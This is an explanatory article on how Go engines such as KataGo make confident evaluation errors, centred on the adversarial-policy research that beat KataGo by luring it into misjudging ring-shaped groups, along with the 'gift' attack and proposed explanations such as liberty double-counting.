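*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, December 2025) reports further confident errors. In life-and-death problems, one player tries to make a group permanently safe and the other tries to kill it. Shih, Wu and colleagues combined a small AlphaZero-style network with a search that can prove the answer. The search finds the region of the board that matters to the result and ignores enemy moves outside it.

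One problem depends on a rare pattern called *ishinoshita*, or "under the stones". A player lets the opponent capture several stones, then plays in the space they leave and captures the opponent's stones in return. Black moves first and can live. After one move in the solution, however, the network rated the position 0.99 from White's side, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a following position it gave −0.61 from Black's side. The signs differ because the viewpoint changes, but both values wrongly favour White, with a near-certain win in the first position and about an 80% chance of winning in the second.

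In a similar problem that White can solve, the network gave Black a value of 0.99 after White's correct first move. The search eventually lowered that value to −0.95 and proved both solutions. For the *ishinoshita* problem, the basic solver needed 522,342 positions, and a version that reuses patterns it has solved needed 46,557. Shih and colleagues suggest the pattern was too rare in the training data.

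These examples can't be used to estimate an error rate either. An experienced amateur chose seven problems from the 83 the solvers had finished, partly for their unusual patterns. The network is also specialized and much smaller than KataGo's.

### When KataGo revises its own opening books

Nobody has solved Go on a 9-by-9 board, but KataGo has searched its openings for far longer than any user would. The resulting opening books are large collections of positions, each evaluated using all the positions that follow from it in the book. According to *KataGo 9x9 opening book is up now!*, KataGo had previously rated a first move on the 3-4 point (third line from one edge, fourth from the other) as probably optimal, but the first 9-by-9 book rated it as probably suboptimal.

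The 2026 revision made the 9-by-9 books about 70% larger. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most opening lines considered drawn stayed that way, while the evaluations of many inferior moves shifted closer to 0% or 100%. Evaluations of some side lines changed sharply, often where a move had looked almost as good as the best one but had a suspicious score estimate. Many of the book's millions of positions flipped from a win to a loss, but all of these were fairly deep in the book and none were in major opening lines.

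The comparison measures how closely KataGo's results after more computation match its earlier ones. A line that stays the same may be correct, or both versions may share an error. The KataGo project says its 7-by-7 books may be close to optimal but is much less sure about 9-by-9.

### Why good calibration can hide the errors

An engine is well calibrated if positions it scores at 99% are won 99% of the time, and likewise for every other score. Calibration is an average over many positions, so it can look almost perfect even when the engine's scores for a small group of them are badly wrong.

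Suppose an engine scores many positions at 99%. For 1,999 out of every 2,000, the score is exactly right. The remaining one has some rare feature and is really won only 5% of the time. The overall win rate is then

(1,999 × 0.99 + 1 × 0.05) / 2,000 = 0.98953

The engine forecast 99% and the result is about 98.95%. To detect this gap of 0.047 percentage points, a tester has to distinguish it from luck. The result of a single 99% forecast has a standard deviation of √(0.99 × 0.01), or about 0.0995. The usual test requires the gap to be at least 1.96 standard errors, so the number of positions needed is roughly

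n = (1.96 × 0.0995 / 0.00047)² ≈ 170,000

Even with that many positions, the test would succeed only about half the time. An 80% chance of success takes around 350,000 positions. The positions must also be independent, and those from the same game share a result, so the tester needs about as many games as positions.

A tester who found the gap still wouldn't know its cause, because an engine that was slightly too optimistic in every position, with a true win rate of 98.95% in each, would produce the same total. This uniform error would be harmless for most users.

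The error is easy to detect once someone knows which feature to look for. The sample of 170,000 contains about 85 of the exceptional positions, and the engine's side would win only about four of them. Finding the feature is the hard part, and the overall win rate gives no help with it. (A later section covers tests that look for inconsistent evaluations without knowing the right answer.)

### Average error and reachable error

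How much each position counts toward an average error rate depends on how the tester samples positions. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found that positions in AlphaZero's Connect Four and Pentago games follow a power law, so a few occur extremely often and many hardly ever. In the simplest such law, the second most common position occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Among a million different positions, the thousand most common would account for about 52% of all occurrences. An error rate measured on ordinary games therefore mostly reflects common positions.

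The tablebase studies avoid this by counting each position once, but they cover only small endings. An opponent trying to exploit an engine would have little reason to steer the game into one, especially since Stockfish can look up the answer. The fortress from the April 2025 game had far too many pieces for any tablebase. The endings also lack the large structures that cause trouble in Go.

A low error rate also doesn't show how easily an opponent can reach the exceptions. Suppose one position in 2,000 is an exception, the opponent has 30 reasonable moves each turn, and the engine's replies are predictable. Over three moves, the opponent can choose among 30³ = 27,000 continuations. If the exceptions were scattered evenly, about 13 of those continuations would end in one. With the same error rate, the opponent could reach none of them if every exception required a structure that the engine's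 own moves prevent.

To prove a win, a game-solving program must find an answer to every move by the losing side, including terrible ones that never occur in self-play. *Game Solving with Online Fine-Tuning* (2023) notes that AlphaZero-style networks can be highly inaccurate in the resulting positions, which turn up throughout the search.

Grupen and colleagues produced such positions deliberately by having AlphaZero play 100,000 games of Connect Four against itself while forcing it to choose the move its search gave the lowest probability. They collected 52,768 different late positions in which the value network predicted the wrong winner, with an average squared error of 2.36 out of a possible 4. They do not say how many positions they examined, so the count does not give an error rate. It does show that a very simple rule for choosing moves can find tens of thousands of errors in a network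 that plays well.

However, the experiment forced AlphaZero to play badly. A real opponent controls only one side and has to reach the error while the engine plays the moves it rates highest.

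## How was KataGo shown to misjudge ring-shaped groups of stones?

An opponent can lead KataGo into a position it badly misjudges in almost every game, even though the opponent controls only its own moves and KataGo plays as it usually does. The structure that loses the game is a cyclic group, meaning a group whose stones link up in a large ring around other stones, and KataGo's own stones form most of it.

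### What a cyclic group looks like

In this simplified example, X is a black stone, O is a white stone and a dot is an empty point:

```
.  O  O  O  O  O  O  .
O  X  X  X  X  X  X  O
O  X  O  O  O  .  X  O
O  X  O  .  O  .  X  O
O  X  O  O  O  .  X  O
O  X  X  X  X  X  X  O
.  O  O  O  O  O  O  .
```

The black ring has three liberties, all in the short empty column on the right. The white stones inside it share those liberties and also have an eye in the middle of their group. As long as the outer white stones are safe, the ring is lost even if Black moves first, because White can fill the three shared points one at a time. Black cannot capture the inner stones first, because filling those points would use up the ring's last liberties while White still had the eye.

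Rings like this are rare in ordinary games. KataGo's author, David Wu, knew before the attack that networks misjudged them. In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu recalled that in about 2020 or 2021 he tested the open-source Go programs Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, and probably MiniGo, and that all of them made the same mistake as KataGo. This is his recollection, not a published test. At that time, nobody had shown that an opponent could reliably produce such rings in a real game. Wang and colleagues did not know about the weakness until the program they had trained began to exploit it.

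### Training a program to beat one engine

Wang and colleagues trained a program, called the adversary, to beat one version of KataGo, called the victim, which stayed unchanged during the experiment. The victim used the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating at the time. The adversary could give the victim's network any position and read its output, as anyone who can run a copy of an engine can, but it had no access to the weights.

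Like KataGo, the adversary had a policy network, a value network and a tree search, but it trained by playing against KataGo instead of a copy of itself. It learned only from positions where it was to move, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

The adversary's search also differed from self-play, in which an engine can use its own policy network to predict both players' moves. The adversary's search used its own network for its own moves and drew the replies from the victim's policy network. Suppose a trap wins (value 1) if the victim ignores it and loses (value 0) if the victim answers it correctly. A search that assumes the best reply values the trap at 0. If the victim's policy network gives the correct answer a probability of 5%, the adversary's search values the trap at about 0.95.

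These predictions are accurate only for a victim that plays without search. The researchers could also run the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns in the tree, but that multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. They mostly used the first method, with 600 visits per move for the adversary.

The adversary started with random weights, so it would almost never have beaten a strong engine and would have had few wins to learn from. The researchers therefore first trained it against a weak, early KataGo network that played without search. Whenever the adversary won more than half its games, it moved on to a later network, and it worked through eleven of them. The researchers then raised the final network's visits in steps up to 131,072, requiring the adversary to win 75% of its games before each increase.

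Training the adversary took about 2,223 days of computing time on a V100 graphics processor, or 14% of the estimated time for training KataGo's own network. The adversary played about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total, but many took a lot of computing time because the victim was searching deeply. A version trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing time already won 94% of its games against a victim using 4,096 visits.

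### The first adversary won by a premature pass

The first adversary the researchers trained found a different weakness. It secured one corner, left KataGo the rest of the board and placed a few stones there. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended.

The experiment used computer rules that remove stones only from areas that Benson's algorithm proves safe. This left scattered adversary stones in most of the empty space KataGo had surrounded, and KataGo got no points for that space because an empty area that touches both colours counts for neither player. Two human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them, and KataGo would have won easily.

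Some Go players objected that this exploited the scoring rules rather than a real weakness. Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained under these rules at least as often as under any others. They had also switched off the options that make it play under human conventions.

In each of 250 of these games, KataGo's value network gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning after its last move. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them. The mistake was the pass, since KataGo could still have won by playing on. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing early, the same adversary lost all 1,000 games. The trick also stopped working once KataGo used 32 or more visits. Misjudging a ring is a different fault because it concerns whether stones on the board can survive, and neither remedy removes it.

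The researchers kept the ban on early passing and trained a second adversary. At around 220 million training steps, it won by capturing large groups with few liberties, and most of these groups were not rings. From about 270 million steps, it relied mainly on capturing rings. It needed nearly 500 million steps to win consistently against a victim that used search, and its training ended at 545 million.

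### One game, from the ring to the capture

The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes Kellin Pelrine's analysis of a typical game. Pelrine is a member of the research team and a strong amateur, ranked 6 dan. Amateur ranks go down from about 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan.

KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. White, the adversary, opened with poor moves, and by move 9 KataGo gave Black more than a 90% chance of winning. A strong human would also have preferred Black.

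At move 20, White began building a small square group that would normally count as dead. Elsewhere White played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, which let Black control the centre. Pelrine suspects this helps the attack, because KataGo tends not to answer moves in an area where it is already strong.

From move 74, White used the seemingly dead stones to help surround Black. Over the next hundred or so moves, Black's stones joined into a ring and White gradually closed in around it. Until move 189, Black could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found that move. After move 189, nothing could save the ring. Play continued for another 109 moves, but Black never recovered.

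### How often the adversary won

Wang and colleagues tested the finished adversary against KataGo with and without the ban on early passing:

| KataGo's visits per move | Early passing | Adversary's wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Banned | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | Allowed | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Banned | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Allowed | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% |

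The results were similar with and without the ban, so the attack did not depend on a side effect of it. The adversary won only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger, the same sizes on which it formed rings. A later section covers much deeper searches.

Most games ended with a large winning margin. *Adversarial policies in Go* shows ten sample games at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them by between 47.5 and 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points. The adversary gives up most of the board to set up the ring, so it has very little left if the capture fails.

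Pelrine's team also looked at ten games the adversary lost. In every one, KataGo formed a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four of the games, the adversary could have captured the ring but played the wrong move. In the other six, KataGo broke through the surrounding stones or connected the ring to another group. Those moves may not mean that KataGo had detected the danger, because they were also natural ways to finish a game it was winning easily.

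The adversary is a poor Go player in general. A novice on the team beat it by 36.5 points playing Black and by 65.5 playing White. The researchers also let the public play it for a month on KGS, an online Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice level. Its search was still predicting KataGo's moves in these games, so it modeled its human opponents poorly, but the researchers doubt that a better model would have helped much.

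### KataGo's evaluation during the games

In the games KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game. It then collapsed, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring.

To measure this, Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's predictions after a 4,096-visit search with the final results. They used cross-entropy loss, which is high when a confident prediction proves wrong. In games the adversary won, the average loss was far above its level in ordinary self-play until about 40 to 50 moves before the end. Because early passing was banned, games usually continued long after the capture.

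The loss can be high even while KataGo's evaluation is correct for perfect play. In the game above, Black had a winning position until move 189, since a simple move would have saved the ring. Until then, a 99% evaluation was correct for perfect play but was a bad forecast of KataGo's own play against this opponent. It became a confident error once the ring could no longer be saved.

To estimate how long that stage lasts, the researchers took 25 random wins by the adversary against victims with relatively little search and found KataGo's last chance to win in each. The capture came 6.4 moves later on average. Since the evaluation often stayed high until one move before the capture, KataGo would often have rated a lost position as a near-certain win for several moves.

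In some games, the evaluation swung up and down before settling on a loss. One randomly chosen game had sudden swings between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight, in which each player makes a threat elsewhere before recapturing. During such a fight, the outlook for a large group can change several times.

The adversary's estimates of its chances were less extreme and changed much more slowly. Its network was far smaller than KataGo's, but it had trained on many such rings. But the adversary had learned to predict the results of games against KataGo, so its estimates are not an independent measure of a position's true value.

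### Do other engines have the same weakness?

Wang and colleagues ran the adversary against two other strong engines without training it further. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, which used 80,000. These rates are low, but a player of novice strength would normally win no games against either engine.

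The lower win rates are more likely due to the adversary having adapted to KataGo's habits than to these engines judging rings better. Its search was still predicting KataGo's moves, but Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo often played different ones. In Wu's tests, both engines also made the same misjudgements as KataGo when the ring was already on the board. In RobertJasiek's thread, Wu suggested that engines differ in how easily an opponent can get them to form a ring simply because they prefer different moves.

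A video on the Chinese site Bilibili shows two commercial-strength engines, FineArt and Golaxy, misjudging prepared positions containing ring-shaped groups. The video doesn't show that an opponent could reach such positions in a real game, but human players have since used the attack to beat the engines FineArt, ELF OpenGo and Sai.

A DeepMind team independently used a similar training method against a copy of AlphaZero. According to Wang and colleagues, that attack won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. They estimate that AlphaZero with 800 visits was between a top-300 human player and slightly superhuman, so this is weaker evidence about superhuman engines than the KataGo results.

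### A human learns the attack

Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then used the same plan without computer help. On the KGS server, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that other people had set up, which was the strongest program available there. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

The plan starts with a small group that the engine will surround. As the engine's stones form a ring around it, the human surrounds the ring from outside and secures its capture before the engine defends. The human also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

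In the game against KataGo with 100,000 visits, Pelrine had the inner group in place by move 36. By move 95, KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in its own ring, so even a perfect player might have completed it. Completing the ring did not lose the game, since KataGo could still have defended it afterwards. Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

Pelrine also gave JBXKata005 three, five and nine handicap stones, which are extra black stones placed on the board before the first move, and won every time. With nine handicap stones, a human professional would win virtually every game against any opponent. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 141, but the surrounding stones had several weak points. JBXKata005 could easily have made its group safe or captured some of those stones. It did neither, lost the ring and resigned at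 move 227.

These wins show that the attack does not depend on an exact sequence of moves or on a computer's predictions of KataGo's replies. Wang and colleagues contrast it with older weaknesses of Go engines, which usually required a particular sequence, disappeared with more search or did not reliably decide the game.

### Is KataGo still superhuman?

After the results became public, some commentators argued that no Go engine was superhuman, because strong human players could beat the best ones. Others replied that KataGo would still beat any professional in a normal game. Much of the disagreement is about what "superhuman" means, but it also raises the question of how to measure an engine's strength.

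KataGo had played few serious games against top professionals, so Wang and colleagues estimated its strength indirectly. They used matches between engines to compare it with ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. They estimated KataGo's Elo rating at about 2,738 without search, the level of a weak professional, and about 4,500 with 512 visits. The best human player at the time was rated 3,845 and would be expected to win about 2% of games against the 512-visit version.

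This method assumes that strength is transitive: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C even more often. The adversary violates this assumption. Its 97.3% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points, which would give it a rating above 5,100, yet novices beat it. Its rating depends almost entirely on who it plays, so no single number can describe its strength.

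KataGo's rating is still a useful guide to games against people who play ordinary Go. KataGo is superhuman in the sense that it wins those games more reliably than any human, but the version Pelrine played doesn't meet a stricter definition, under which no human could win regularly even after studying the engine's weaknesses.

The stricter definition is the relevant one whenever an opponent can choose which kind of position to aim for. One objection is that it is unfair to a fixed engine, because humans can play the engine repeatedly until they find a weakness, while it learns nothing from its losses. Any imperfect player has weaknesses that a patient opponent could find, but a strong human would not need to lose repeatedly to avoid this trap, since the saving move is often obvious to players far below KataGo's level.

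### Shin Jin-seo's win in July 2026

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in a match in Seoul in July 2026. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* describes Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo, although Pelrine had already done so by 2023. Pelrine used a known blind spot and could win even when he gave the engine nine stones, whereas Shin received two stones and tried to keep the lead they provided.

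Lantz, in *go lives*, compares a two-stone handicap to roughly one extra move at the start. A Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), values the handicap at about 17 points. Shin also had five hours of thinking time per game, then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

Shin lost the first game badly but won the second by 4.5 points. In the second game, Shin chose a long, complicated corner sequence known as Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger. According to 羊城晚报, Shin chose it because it fills a large part of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up. Go engines used to misplay some variations of this opening, and Wang and colleagues list it among their known weaknesses, but Wu had already dealt with the problem in KataGo by adding a large collection of variations to its training.

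In the third game, Shin avoided complicated fights and concentrated on securing territory. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), citing the Korean news agency Yonhap, Shin attacked at move 80 and turned a large area between the top edge and the centre into territory. Shin won by 11.5 points.

Neither report mentions a ring or any other known blind spot. The final scores also suggest ordinary games. Capturing a large ring often decides a game by more than 100 points, but Shin won both games by less than the 17 points the handicap was worth. KataGo recovered part of the deficit each time.

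At the start of the third game, Shin reportedly had an 18.5-point lead and a 99% chance of winning. KataGo had won the first game with the same handicap, and 观察者网 notes that it had dominated earlier two-stone games against professionals. The 99% is presumably an engine's forecast for two players as strong as itself, and a human is much less likely to keep the lead against KataGo.

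## Why do Go networks misread ring-shaped groups?

KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and several other engines all misjudge large rings, so the cause is probably something they have in common. In early 2023, David Wu suggested in the comments on the blog post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that the networks count a group's liberties by adding them up from stone to stone. In his explanation, this works for a group that branches like a tree, but counts the same liberties more than once when a group closes into a ring.

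### Adding up liberties from stone to stone

These engines used convolutional networks, which process the board in many layers. Each layer updates every point using information from that point and the points right next to it. Information therefore moves only one point per layer and needs dozens of layers to travel along a large group. KataGo's network also averages some information over the whole board, but those averages don't show which liberties belong to which group.

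In Wu's account, each stone passes a running total to the next stone. The total is the number of liberties next to that stone plus the total that arrived from the stone before it. For stones numbered along a line, let ℓᵢ be the number of liberties next to stone i, and let rₜ(i) be the total that stone i passes on after t layers. Then

rₜ(i) = ℓᵢ + rₜ₋₁(i − 1)

with every total starting at zero. A second total runs the other way. To get the count for the whole group, a stone adds the totals from both sides to its own liberties.

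As an illustration, take twelve stones with one liberty each next to stones 3, 6, 9 and 12, so that the group has four liberties. In a straight chain, stones 1 and 12 are the ends. In a ring, stone 12 also connects to stone 1. The table shows the count at stone 6, as the totals from the two sides plus the stone's own liberty:

| Layers | Straight chain | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
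| 6 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 |
| 12 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 |
| 24 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 8 + 8 + 1 = 17 |

The chain's count reaches the correct four and stays there, because nothing arrives from beyond the ends. The ring's count is wrong after six layers, when the liberty next to stone 12 has arrived from both sides and is counted twice. After 12 layers, each direction's total has gone around the ring once. After 24 layers, the total from each direction is eight liberties, twice the true number, and the stone's combined count is 17.

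Branches don't cause this problem, because only one path connects any two stones in a tree-shaped group, so information about each liberty reaches each stone exactly once. Most groups also contain small loops, such as the stones around a one-point eye. Wu expects the network to handle these because a few layers can cover the whole loop and self-play produces enormous numbers of them.

To count correctly on a large ring, the network would have to track which stones it had already included in each total. That takes more capacity and is harder to learn. Wu compares the fault to a common programming mistake, in which a program traverses a graph without recording the points it has visited. Such a program can work perfectly on trees but fail on loops.

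Double-counting would also explain why the network is so confident in its error. Suppose the ring in the example, which has only four liberties, is racing an enemy group with six. Neither group has eyes, and they share no liberties. The ring loses even if its owner moves first. A network that counts 17 liberties for the ring would predict an easy win, because in ordinary games a group that far ahead hardly ever loses a race.

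The network may also miscount eyes, which would make the error worse. In a post quoted in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu describes the network as walking along a group in every direction and counting eyes as well as liberties. If it counts a single eye twice, the group appears permanently safe.

Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right, though perhaps not in its details.

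### Opening the ring

If the closed ring causes the error, opening it should remove the error even when the rest of the fight stays the same. Wu tested this with three kinds of position. In the first, a group surrounded enemy stones and linked back to itself. In the other two, the group surrounded the enemy stones just as tightly, but a diagonal cut kept it from closing. KataGo consistently misjudged the first kind but not the others, whether the surrounding group's liberties were mostly outside or mostly shared with the stones inside.

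The blog post's author doubted Wu's explanation because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which the liberties lie inside a group. Wu replied that this ability supports the explanation, since KataGo handles interior liberties until the group forms a large ring.

KataGo's ownership predictions show which groups it predicts will survive, and so where the mistake is. In RobertJasiek's thread, Wu reports making small edits to many positions, such as filling an eye, removing a liberty or cutting a connection. The big error appeared when an edit closed the ring, and merely surrounding another group was not enough to produce it.

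Wang and colleagues ran a stricter version of this test. They made pairs of positions, one with a complete ring and one without, by changing only the colour of one or two stones or moving one stone by one point. In one handmade pair, the change didn't affect the score, any group's liberty count or the best next moves, but many versions of KataGo's network still evaluated the two boards very differently. The same happened with a position from a game Kellin Pelrine had played against KataGo, where the change altered the score by at most one point.

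These tests are good evidence that the ring matters, but they don't show that the network adds up liberties along it. In an older, related experiment, Wu trained small networks with too few layers for information to cross the board, then looked at their ownership predictions for large groups. The networks predicted that stones near a group's eyes were alive, but not that more distant stones of the same group were, even though connected stones live or die together. Information about eyes evidently travels along the group only as far as the number of layers allows.

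KataGo also misjudges some rings that are still missing a stone, which complicates the explanation because a ring with a gap is just a bent chain. The network may be treating stones that are almost certain to connect as if they were already connected, which would be sensible in ordinary play.

### Differences inside the network

Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an evaluation. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. The researchers looked for channels that changed when they opened a ring.

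In layer 25, the activations for the two positions were fairly similar. In layer 26, two or three channels differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels differed in both the hand-made pair and the pair from Pelrine's game, and less strongly in a pair where the ring was not in danger. As a check, the researchers made a similar edit to a position where the ring was already broken, and the difference disappeared.

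They then compared the attacked network with a later one trained on ring positions. Given the same ring position, the two networks differed most clearly in those same channels of layer 26. Retraining the network and breaking the ring therefore had similar effects on these channels.

The error may start before layer 26, however. When the researchers compared whole layers, the retrained network began to differ noticeably from the old one at around layer 16 and sharply at around layer 21, so the channels in layer 26 may only reflect a mistake made in earlier layers. The differences in these channels also cover the entire board, whereas a running total of liberties should appear mainly on the stones of the ring. This looks more like an estimate of who is winning. The comparison used only a few positions.

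### A transformer with the same weakness

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a Go engine without convolution to test whether convolution causes these misreadings. Their engine uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly and so doesn't need to pass totals from stone to stone. The network has 16 layers and trained entirely on games it played against itself.

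The engine had to be strong for the test to be meaningful. The project's page *Vision transformer* estimates the engine's rating at 3,877 with 32,768 visits per move, about the level of the best professionals. With 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals and lost the other after misplaying the Flying Dagger opening. In the rematch, the professional agreed to avoid that opening, and the engine won.

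The transformer also lost to ring attacks. The adversary that Wang and colleagues had trained against KataGo won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, without further training. The adversary had occasionally beaten Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo in the same way. After further training against the transformer, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine beat the transformer at the same setting with a ring attack and no computer help.

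Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause, or more precisely, that a network can have the weakness without it. Their transformer may have learned its own way to double-count liberties, since it can pass information between neighbouring stones, or it may make a different mistake with the same result. Wu had said beforehand that a transformer might do better or worse. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would judge rings correctly. Theirs was also trained with less than 4% of the computation used to train the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked.

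A network's design still seems to affect how often it makes the error. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2024) compared two ten-block networks trained on the same million games between strong human players. One used only convolutional blocks, while the other replaced three of them with transformer blocks.

The researchers took 24 games in which the adversary used rings against KataGo and had each network predict, on a scale from −1 to 1, who would end up owning the ring's stones. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. They then had the adversary play 720 games from positions that already contained a ring. It succeeded in 70.4% of games against the convolutional network but only 23.9% against the mixed one.

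That is a large improvement, but the mixed network was still poor at judging rings. Always predicting 0, which means "no idea", would give an error of exactly 1. An average of 1.07 could come from a network that is usually right and sometimes completely wrong, or from one that is moderately wrong most of the time. The adversary also had no chance to adapt to the new network, and such adaptation had raised its win rate against the transformer of Tseng and colleagues from a few percent to 78%. (A later section covers KataGo's own transformer networks, which appeared in 2026.)

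### Rarity, self-play and generalization

Wu's explanation also relies on the training data, and the transformer test doesn't contradict that part. Wu guesses that fewer than 0.1% of games naturally contain a large ring that isn't already safe for some other reason. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes news in the Go world.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often rings appeared in self-play games, but KataGo's later training offers indirect evidence that they were rare. In that training, a few tenths of a percent of self-play games began with a ring on the board, and within two months the network's predictions had changed dramatically in many such positions. Wu infers that rings must have appeared in a much smaller share of earlier games, since otherwise the network would already have learned from them.

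The rings that do occur in training often reinforce the misreading, because many of them survive. A false eye is one the opponent can destroy by capturing some of the stones around it, which normally have no other link to the rest of the group. In a ring, those stones may also connect the long way round, so two eyes that would normally be false can keep the whole group alive. Go players call such a group a two-headed dragon. A network that overcounts its eyes or liberties correctly predicts survival for the wrong reason, and training rewards the prediction.

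Self-play can reinforce the error. When both copies of the network evaluate a ring as safe, it tends to survive and become another training example of a safe ring. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play against an opponent that makes the same error a likely remaining cause.

However, the experiment by Ju and colleagues suggests that the error doesn't require self-play. Their convolutional network learned from human games and still misjudged rings badly. Human players rarely build vulnerable rings, so those games would also have contained few examples. An opponent with a different style would help only if it created rings and attacked them.

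Rarity alone can't explain these misreadings. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked had learned from about 57 million games. If only 0.1% of them contained rings, that would still be 57,000 games. Even a hundredth of that number would be far more than a human player needs, because someone who can count an ordinary capturing race can apply the same method to a ring the first time they see one.

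Self-play teaches Go networks to handle many kinds of ordinary races fairly well, but apparently too little of that knowledge carries over to rings. The networks therefore need examples of each kind of ring, and Wu points out that fights around rings take a huge number of forms. The ring may have a large eye, a small eye or none, and the group inside may be alive, dead or undecided. There may also be kos, or an outside group in the same race. Just five features with three possibilities each give 243 combinations.

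### Giving away two stones

A second weakness supports this view because it involves neither a ring nor a large group. Tseng and colleagues found it by attacking KataGo's strongest network of December 2023, which had trained on ring positions for a year. They took an early version of the original adversary that did not yet rely on rings and trained it further against the new network. This adversary won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits per move. Its training took about 6% as much computation as KataGo's.

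The researchers call this the gift attack, because KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. It goes as follows:

1. KataGo adds a stone to one of its own stones next to a dead group of the adversary's, which lets the adversary capture both.
2. The adversary captures the two stones with a single stone.
3. KataGo would like to capture that stone straight back. This would restore the arrangement of stones from before the gift, so the superko rule forbids it.
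4. The adversary uses the extra move to complete an eye, and the dead group comes back to life.

The ordinary ko rule would allow the recapture, since the arrangement it repeats dates from before KataGo's gift. The version of superko used here, positional superko, ignores whose turn it is.

The project's page *Positional adversarial training* describes a typical game. KataGo's win probability reached 98% by move 24. From move 206, KataGo repeatedly offered two stones, which was harmless at first because the adversary would have gained nothing by taking them. At move 263, the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, so one more eye would save its group there. KataGo offered two stones again at move 344. The adversary captured them and had its second eye three moves after the offer. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by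 10.5 points.

Tseng and colleagues found the gift puzzling because KataGo had trained with superko rules and receives an input that marks the moves those rules forbid. But the input covers only the current position, and the recapture doesn't become illegal until two moves after the gift. Even without superko, KataGo would gain nothing by offering the stones.

Wu examined the network's raw outputs and found that its predictions for these positions stayed the same when the superko rule changed. The rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. The same shape also appears fairly often in ordinary games, where a different order of moves makes the gift harmless. Wu's best guess is that the network learned from those games that the shape is safe and never learned the exception.

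The attack takes only two or three moves, so search finds it more easily than the capture of a ring. Pelrine repeated it by hand when KataGo used a single visit, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo didn't offer the stones.

The gift attack needs no long chain of stones, so Wu's double-counting explanation can't apply to it. Both errors involve a common pattern with a rare exception. A surrounding group with plenty of liberties is usually safe, and the gift shape is usually harmless. In both cases the network applied the usual result to the exception, even though the correct result is clear under the rules of Go.

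### Has the network learned what a living group is?

These errors surprised many people because liberties and living groups are among the first things a Go player learns. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* reports that its author had been certain AlphaGo and its successors would have learned these basic concepts robustly. The post concludes that KataGo instead learned something similar that worked well enough during training. It takes this as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts because of how the world is structured. If learners don't arrive at the same concept of liberties, in a game with such simple rules, they seem less likely to do so elsewhere.

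Wu replied that two simple concepts of a group's liberties fit the data. One is the set of all empty points next to the group, which is how the rules define liberties. The other is the total reached by walking outward along the group and adding up liberties on the way. The first is more elegant mathematically, but the second is easier to compute because it doesn't require tracking what has already been counted. The two almost always agree in ordinary games, so even a slight bias toward the easier computation can determine which one the network learns.

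This makes the error less surprising, but it still implies that the network lacks the general concept, which is the post's main claim. It also doesn't show how much is missing. The post distinguishes between a network that almost has the right concepts, with one or two faults that further training could remove, and one with so many faults that new attacks can always exploit another. The second is more plausible than it would be if double-counting were the only problem, because there are many varieties of ring fight and the gift attack exploits a separate weakness.

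RobertJasiek raised the opposite objection in the forum thread, asking how Wu could say that the network had generalized a concept wrongly when nobody had shown that it represents groups or their survival at all. Wu answered, "Definitely it's not proven!" Wu based the claim on the edited positions, what researchers know about similar image networks, and a colleague's brief, unpublished look at KataGo's activations. Wu also expects that the network tracks something less exact than a liberty count, closer to the number of moves the opponent would actually need to capture the group.

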